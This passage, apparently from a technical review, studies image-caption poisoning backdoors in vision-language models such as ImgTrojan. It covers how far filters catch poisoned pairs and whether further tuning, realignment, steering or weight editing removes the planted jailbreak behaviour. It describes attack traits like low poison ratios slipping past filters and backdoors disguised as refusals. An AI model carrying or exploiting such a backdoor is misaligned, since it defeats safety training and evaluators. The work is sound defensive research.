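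TraceGuard's results are also sensitive to the setup. It caught every poisoned example in a dataset built with BadCLIP++, an attack on CLIP training. About 0.3 percent of that dataset was poisoned, judging by the reported figures. When the researchers built new versions of the dataset with different poison ratios, TraceGuard caught none of the poisoned examples at the four nonzero ratios they tested below 5 percent, while removing 10 percent of each version. When they replaced the CLIP model used for the comparisons with a related one, the share of poisoned examples it caught in the original dataset fell from 100 to 1 percent.

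These failures matter for ImgTrojan, whose poison ratio never exceeded 1 percent. TraceGuard also assumes that poisoned examples reinforce one another through a shared pattern. A single jailbreak prompt has no other examples to share a pattern with, so TraceGuard might not select it for removal even if the neighbor score ranks it as suspicious.

For datasets of about 100,000 examples, the two stages that Li and colleagues timed took a total of 29 to 54 minutes on a machine with H100 processors. Screening fine-tuning datasets of this size therefore seems manageable, which weakens the assumption that it requires too much computation for developers.

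### Filters that examine the model's attention

Some filters run the suspect data through a vision-language model and examine its internal activity. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning*, first fine-tune the model on the suspect dataset. For each example they then measure how widely the model spreads its attention over the image when it begins its answer. If aₜ is the share of attention on image token t, the entropy is

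H = −Σₜ aₜ log aₜ.

In LLaVA-1.5, attention spread evenly over all 576 image tokens has an entropy of about 6.4. If all the attention falls on the nine tokens that a small patch touches, the entropy is at most 2.2. The filter removes the group of examples with unusually low entropy, and the model is then retrained on the rest.

The researchers report that this method brings the success rate of patch attacks close to zero. Like heatmaps, it would probably help less when the whole picture is the trigger. A single poisoned pair would also not form a group. The method requires an extra round of fine-tuning, and the model from that round may contain the backdoor, which makes it unsafe to deploy.

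*Beyond Static Cues* (2026) describes a newer filter that also compares the model's outputs when given the picture and text together, the text alone, and the picture alone. This could work better when the trigger is an image, since the picture determines the planted reply. In tests with Qwen3-VL, the filter clearly separated clean from poisoned examples, but the triggers were patches, blended pictures, distortions and phrases, not unaltered photographs.

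### What near-perfect detection leaves behind

Even a very good filter can let a poisoned pair through. If it detects each of n poisoned pairs with probability d, and the detections are independent, the probability that it misses at least one is

P = 1 − dⁿ.

Tao and colleagues calculate the probability that at least one of 100 poisoned pairs gets past a filter that detects each pair with 99 percent probability. It is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63.4 percent. With ten pairs it is 9.6 percent, and with one pair it is 1 percent. To keep the risk below 5 percent with 100 pairs, the filter would need to detect each pair with about 99.95 percent probability.

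Independence means that missing one pair doesn't make missing another more likely. This is doubtful when all the pairs contain the same text. An instruction detector would probably flag either all 100 copies of the prompt or none of them. If so, the chance of missing any is 1 percent, however many copies there are. CLIP's errors depend partly on the picture, so they should be closer to independent.

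The formula also assumes that the detection rate d stays the same as the number of poisoned pairs n changes. A filter that looks for repetition may detect 99 percent of poisoned pairs when there are 100 and none when there is only one. The 1 percent risk of missing a single pair therefore applies only to filters that can judge a pair without finding others like it.

A single missed pair is not always enough for an attack, since one poisoned image worked with only one of ImgTrojan's two prompts. But an attack can still work after a filter catches most of the poison. TraceGuard caught 91 percent of the poison from ToxicTextCLIP, another attack on CLIP training. When Li and colleagues removed only the examples it caught, the attack still succeeded 79 percent of the time, compared with 1.6 percent when they removed all the poison.

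For attacks that need very few examples, average recall is less informative than the false-positive rate at a threshold loose enough to catch every poisoned example. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026), a study of poison detection for CLIP, uses this measure. Calculating it requires knowing which examples are poisoned, so a developer would first have to plant some harmless test captions.

Someone has to review the false positives, or clean data is lost by discarding them. At TraceGuard's average false-positive rate of 5.4 percent, a dataset of 10,000 pairs with one poisoned caption would produce about 540 false alarms. A reviewer who needs ten seconds to see whether a caption describes its picture could check them in an hour and a half. For a million pairs, the review would take 150 hours.

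Discarding flagged pairs without review may do little harm to the model. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, removing 10 percent of the data did not significantly affect normal performance. But screening can remove a much larger share of some data sources than of others. When Li and colleagues ran TraceGuard on a clean mixture of four equal-sized sources, it removed 20 percent of the examples overall, but 41 percent from one source and 6 percent from another.

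## Testing whether further training removes the behavior

If a poisoned pair gets past the filters, the model is trained on it. Developers often train finished models further for unrelated reasons. This further training might remove the planted behavior even if nobody is looking for it, or it might leave the behavior in place and make it harder to notice.

### Three kinds of later training

Ordinary instruction tuning continues training the model on everyday examples, few of which are refusals. Realignment trains it on examples of refusal. Training aimed at the trigger uses the trigger image again, but pairs it with a correct response.

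In ImgTrojan's two-turn attack, success depends on how often the model recalls the planted prompt (r), how often it complies once the prompt is in the conversation (s), and how often it answers harmful requests without recalling the prompt (b). Ordinary tuning could lower r by overwriting the link between image and prompt, and it could raise or lower s and b. Realignment should mainly lower s and b, and should have little effect on r because it does not show the model the trigger image. Training aimed at the trigger affects r directly.

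Realignment may be less effective against the direct design in *BackdoorVLM*. The poisoned data in that design already includes refusals, and a realignment dataset without the trigger image is much like them, so training on it could leave the backdoor intact.

### ImgTrojan after 10,000 clean examples

Tao and colleagues tested ordinary instruction tuning by training their poisoned 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 models, which had seen 92 poisoned pairs (1 percent), on 10,000 clean examples drawn at random from LLaVA's instruction data. ChatGPT presumably judged the replies, since the rates before this training match its scores in the main experiment.

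| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Fiction prompt, before | Fiction prompt, after | Reversal prompt, before | Reversal prompt, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success in two turns, percent | 28.1 | 39.6 | 83.5 | 20.3 |
| Attack success in one turn, percent | 0.4 | 28.4 | 20.3 | 18.9 |
| BLEU | 6.47 | 2.52 | 6.77 | 2.36 |
| CIDEr | 5.67 | 3.81 | 7.13 | 4.31 |

Tao and colleagues conclude that the attack persists, because its success rate held steady or rose in three of the four settings. The survey *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026) repeats the claim.

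Counting settings is misleading here because two of the three had no working attack before the extra training. Their one-turn rates were 0.4 and 20.3 percent, both below the 21.6 percent of plain harmful requests that the untuned model answered, so these settings cannot show that an attack persisted.

The two-turn reversal prompt had been the strongest attack in the study. After further training, its success rate fell 63 points to 20.3 percent, about the untuned model's level. The one-turn version succeeded 18.9 percent of the time, so asking for a description first no longer helped the attacker.

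Only the fiction prompt's two-turn result suggests that the behavior persists after further training. The rate was 39.6 percent, well above the untuned model's rate and 11 points above the one-turn rate. If each rate comes from about 460 responses, as the main results seem to, chance is unlikely to explain the 11-point gap. The other retrained model's rate barely rose with the same extra turn, which is evidence against the extra turn simply making models more compliant whatever the image shows. Some of the link between the image and the fiction prompt may therefore have survived.

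The caption scores suggest that the extra training overwrote much of the earlier tuning. It reversed 86 percent of the rise in BLEU for the fiction model and 90 percent for the reversal model, and it lowered both CIDEr scores to slightly below the untuned model's 4.59. This is unsurprising, since LLaVA-1.5's developers had tuned it on the same collection before releasing it. The extra examples moved both models back toward that released state, and the effect of the planted captions may have faded along with the new style of description.

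Even so, a success rate at the baseline does not prove that the link is gone, because the model might still write out the reversal prompt and then refuse the request that follows. Tao and colleagues do not report how often the retrained models wrote out either prompt. They also give no Llama Guard scores for this test, so ChatGPT's labeling errors could account for much of the remaining 20.3 percent.

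### What the missing control would decide

Tao and colleagues suggest that the fiction prompt's rates rose because instruction tuning makes a model more conversational and less likely to refuse. If they are right, at least part of the rise is a loss of safety that doesn't depend on the trigger, and a model trained without poisoned data should show it too.

The clean-tuned control answered 8.8 percent of harmful requests, but it did not receive the additional 10,000 examples. If it had received them and then answered about 28 percent of requests in one turn, the poisoned model's jump from 0.4 to 28.4 percent would not be evidence that the poison had an effect. If the control had stayed near 9 percent, the poison would be the more likely cause of the jump.

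The two-turn result needs the same comparison, with the control describing the same images first. If the control scored near 40 percent, there would be no remaining evidence that the behavior persists. If it scored near 28 percent, about 11 points would be attributable to the planted prompt.

Ordinary tuning could plausibly cause a rise of this size. *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025) reports that the released Qwen2-VL-7B failed to refuse 0.38 percent of harmful requests, and that this rose to 45.38 percent after general-purpose tuning of its language model alone. The model had no planted trigger, and the requests contained no attack.

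### What realignment repairs

Zong and colleagues used VLGuard's roughly 3,000 instruction–response pairs in two ways. In some runs they mixed the pairs into LLaVA-1.5's instruction data, making up about 0.3 percent of the total. In others they trained the finished model on the pairs and 5,000 ordinary examples, which took less than an hour on two A100 processors. The table gives the percentage of requests that the 7-billion-parameter model answered, with full fine-tuning.

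| Type of request | Before | VLGuard mixed in | VLGuard added afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, text only | 6.45 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Harmful, text only, with an instruction on how to begin | 78.27 | 10.58 | 13.08 |
| Harmful, written out inside an image | 90.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Harmful, about a safe image | 87.46 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| About a harmful image | 72.62 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| Safe, but sounding unsafe | 91.20 | 82.40 | 80.80 |

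The second row is the most relevant to ImgTrojan because the added instruction works like a weak jailbreak prompt. Realignment cut compliance in that row by more than four fifths but did not eliminate it. This suggests that VLGuard would lower s for a planted prompt, though ImgTrojan's prompts are different and appear in the model's own reply.

The success of realignment depends heavily on what the training data contains. When Zong and colleagues left out the ordinary examples, the model answered only 41.6 percent of the safe questions that sound unsafe. A tester who counted only harmful answers would miss this problem. When the researchers used text-only refusals instead of VLGuard, the model refused every plain text request but still answered 85 percent of harmful requests about safe images. Repairing a vision-language model therefore requires refusal examples that include images.

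In another run, the model trained on safety data without privacy examples and still learned to reject harmful images involving privacy. This generalization across subjects is encouraging, but it may not extend to a trigger image, because the model has learned a specific response to that image and VLGuard contains no examples that contradict it. The main experiments do not include a planted trigger image, and none of the removal studies below tests VLGuard on one.

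Newer results are less favorable to VLGuard, even without a planted trigger. *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied VLGuard to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and used GPT-4o to judge their replies to three sets of jailbreak attacks. The average attack success rate fell from 38.8 to 14.4 percent for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 68.7 to 24.0 percent for LLaVA-1.5-7B. VLGuard did worst on the set where the harm lies in the combination of picture and question. Attacks from that set still succeeded against LLaVA-1.5-7B 42.6 percent of the time, down from 65.5. The four tuned models also refused between 9 and 13 percent of harmless requests.

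Yang and colleagues were comparing VLGuard with their own method, so they had a stake in the outcome. Their method trains on 4,200 neutral questions about 700 threatening images and uses no refusals. It brought LLaVA-1.5-7B to 23.8 percent, almost the same as VLGuard, and the model refused only 1.8 percent of harmless requests. Training without examples of refusal can evidently improve safety scores a good deal, which is one more reason not to treat an improved score as proof that a specific behavior is gone.

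### Partial recovery from harmful training

Gulati and Raval tried to repair a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model that they had trained on racist answers about faces, with no trigger. They assumed that a developer would not know what the harmful data contained, so they fine-tuned the model on about 2,000 safe examples from an unrelated subject. Its misalignment score fell from 70.7 to 40.8 out of 100, while the original model scored 1.4.

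They also tried steering, which changes the model's internal activity while it writes and leaves the weights alone. At a given layer, let h_tuned(x) and h_original(x) be the activity of the misaligned and original models on prompt x. The steering vector c is the average difference over a set of prompts,

c = mean of [h_tuned(x) − h_original(x)],

and the software replaces h_tuned with h_tuned − αc at every step. The best setting (layer 20, α = 1.7) lowered the score to 50.4. The same strength at layer 25 left it at 69.1, probably because steering that hard made the replies less coherent. At α = 1.1 the two layers gave nearly the same score, about 55, so a developer can't assume that a stronger correction is a better one.

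Retraining and steering vectors would probably both work less well against a planted trigger. Gulati and Raval's model misbehaved on ordinary pictures, so retraining had something to correct. A steering vector averaged over ordinary prompts would capture little of a behavior that appears only with one image.

### Clean tuning against planted triggers

The most direct removal tests on vision-language models use backdoors that make the model produce a fixed phrase, so they measure whether the trigger still works but not whether refusals return. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* covers six such backdoors, planted in the component that connects the encoder to the language model. As one defense, the researchers trained each poisoned model for two passes over 1,000 clean examples.

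Further training did very little to remove the behavior in LLaVA-1.5-7B. On captioning, five of the six attacks still succeeded 84 to 98 percent of the time, and the success rate of the sixth fell from 82 to 28 percent. On question answering, the success rates of all six stayed above 87 percent.

Clean tuning had mixed results on Qwen3-VL-8B. Afterward, the captioning attacks succeeded between 5 and 96 percent of the time. On question answering, the success rates of five of the six attacks fell to 7 percent or less, but the model's score on ordinary questions also fell, in one case from 83.6 to 8.7. In these five cases, the tuning apparently removed the backdoor by damaging the model broadly. In the sixth, the score held up and the attack still succeeded 94 percent of the time.

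The method that the researchers propose, OrthoPurify, edits the weights instead of retraining the poisoned model. It first trains a copy of the released model on 64 clean examples for eight steps, which is enough to show the main directions in which normal tuning changes each weight matrix. It then compares these with the ten main directions of the suspect model's change, ΔW, and collects in a matrix D those that lie more than 50 degrees away from normal ones. The repaired weights are

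W_repaired = W_suspect − ΔW D Dᵀ.

The attack's success rate fell to zero in all the main tests. In one run, the whole procedure took 46 seconds, while clean tuning took 25 minutes. The choice of directions matters, because removing the same number of random directions left success rates anywhere from 0 to 100 percent. The other defenses, including clean tuning, were unreliable because they left at least 93 percent of the change (measured by its squared size) along the directions this procedure removes.

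ImgTrojan would be a harder case for OrthoPurify. The backdoors OrthoPurify was tested on used hundreds of poisoned examples with a shared trigger, enough to account for one of the main directions of change. Several of those attacks still worked when the researchers compared only three directions instead of ten. A single poisoned caption among 9,198 may not produce a direction of its own in the top ten, and nobody has tested OrthoPurify on such a model.

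Clean tuning barely weakened these backdoors, but it returned ImgTrojan's reversal prompt to baseline. This may be because Tao and colleagues used ten times as many clean examples and also updated the language model. Each of their trigger images also relied on one poisoned pair, while the backdoors in the other study had hundreds of examples reinforcing the same response. A link learned from so few examples may be easier to overwrite, but no experiment has varied the number of poisoned examples while keeping the later training fixed.

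### Showing the model the trigger again

*Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares clean tuning with training aimed at the trigger. The models tested, LLaDA-V and LaViDa, fill in blanks throughout a reply instead of writing it from left to right. The researchers used a small black patch to plant three behaviors: refusing ordinary requests, inserting a fixed marker, and calling a dog a boat.

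The clean-tuning baseline trains the model only on clean examples, as if a perfect filter had removed every poisoned one. In LLaDA-V, the attacks still succeeded 95.0, 74.5 and 78.5 percent of the time. The clean examples never include the trigger, so they don't contradict what the model learned about it.

Their own method keeps the triggered images and replaces the answers. For every training example, it finds the image vectors that most affect the start of the reply, blanks out 30 percent of them (50 percent in LaViDa), and has the poisoned model answer again. With the patch hidden, the model usually gives a normal answer. The researchers then fine-tune the model on all the new answers, paired with the complete images. The attack's success rate fell to between 0.5 and 1 percent in LLaDA-V and to at most 1.5 percent in LaViDa. Without the blanking step, it stayed at 88 percent or more.

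This approach does not require knowing which examples are poisoned. It also worked on a trigger blended across the entire picture, where the attack's success rate fell from 93 to 0.5 percent. It is less certain to work on an unaltered trigger image, because the model might still recognize the photograph from the vectors left uncovered.

A simpler option for a developer who already has the trigger image is to train the model on that image, paired with an accurate caption and with refusals of harmful requests. A developer who still has the dataset could also discard the suspect pairs and restart training from the released model. This differs from clean tuning of the poisoned model, even with the same examples, because the released model was never trained on the suspect pairs.

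### Evidence from text models and other ways in

Persistence also depends on how the attacker designs the backdoor. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026) describes one for text-only models in which the triggered answer opens like a refusal and turns harmful later. It succeeded 96.5 percent of the time on average and withstood every defense the researchers tried, while earlier jailbreak backdoors held up less well. A judge that checks only the opening words, like the one in *BackdoorVLM*, would score these answers as refusals, so the backdoor would wrongly appear to have been removed.

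*Under the Skin* cites earlier evidence that simple word triggers in text models can survive standard safety tuning. Its own experiments test whether a backdoor planted through text spreads to images. Its robustness test changes the pictures and requests but does not retrain the model, so it provides no evidence that the backdoor survives further training. The paper shows, as ImgTrojan's typed prompts did, that one backdoor can be activated in more than one way, so a retest that uses only the trigger image could miss the others.

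### A retest before and after retraining

Suppose a developer plans to repair a poisoned LLaVA-1.5-7B by tuning it on 10,000 clean examples, and an auditor has some of the trigger images. Before the repair, the auditor selects 200 harmful requests, without first checking which ones the model answers, and chooses five trigger images and five ordinary images from the same dataset. The auditor uses these same requests and images before and after the repair, with the same judge, judge instructions and generation settings. Each test pairs every request with every image, giving 1,000 replies for each kind of image.

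The auditor runs one-turn and two-turn versions of this test on the poisoned model and on a clean-tuned control. The developer then trains both models on the same 10,000 examples in the same order, and the auditor repeats the test. The table shows two invented outcomes for the two-turn version.

| Harmful answers, percent | Before | After, outcome A | After, outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model, trigger images | 80 | 30 | 30 |
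| Poisoned model, other images | 10 | 28 | 8 |
| Control, trigger images | 9 | 27 | 7 |
| Control, other images | 9 | 27 | 7 |
| Effect of the planted trigger, in points | 70 | 2 | 22 |

The last row is the difference between two differences, as in (80 − 10) − (9 − 9) = 70. In both outcomes, the model still gives harmful answers to trigger images 30 percent of the time. In outcome A, the trigger no longer has an effect, but the new training has weakened refusals for every image, so the developer needs to realign the model. In outcome B, nearly a third of the trigger's effect remains. ImgTrojan's published results are not enough to distinguish these outcomes.

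With 1,000 replies per row, the 2-point figure in outcome A has a margin of error of about ±6 points. With 200 replies per row, the margin would be about ±12 points, too wide to rule out a weak trigger. The true margins are larger because the same requests and images recur and training runs differ.

The auditor also asks both models to describe each trigger image several times and searches the replies for the planted prompt. If the poisoned model still writes out the prompt but refuses the next request, the repair has suppressed the behavior without removing the link between the image and the prompt, and later tuning could bring the harmful answers back. To check for that, the auditor can run one more round of ordinary tuning and repeat the test. The auditor can also type the prompt directly to see whether the model still responds to it unusually strongly.

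People should read a sample of replies from before and after retraining, since retraining changes how a model writes and may change the judge's errors. Scores on ordinary captions and questions show whether the repair worked only by damaging the model. If the developer trains on corrected trigger images, the auditor should keep a few other trigger images out of that training and test them separately. If only the corrected images lose their effect, the repair works only for triggers that someone has already found.
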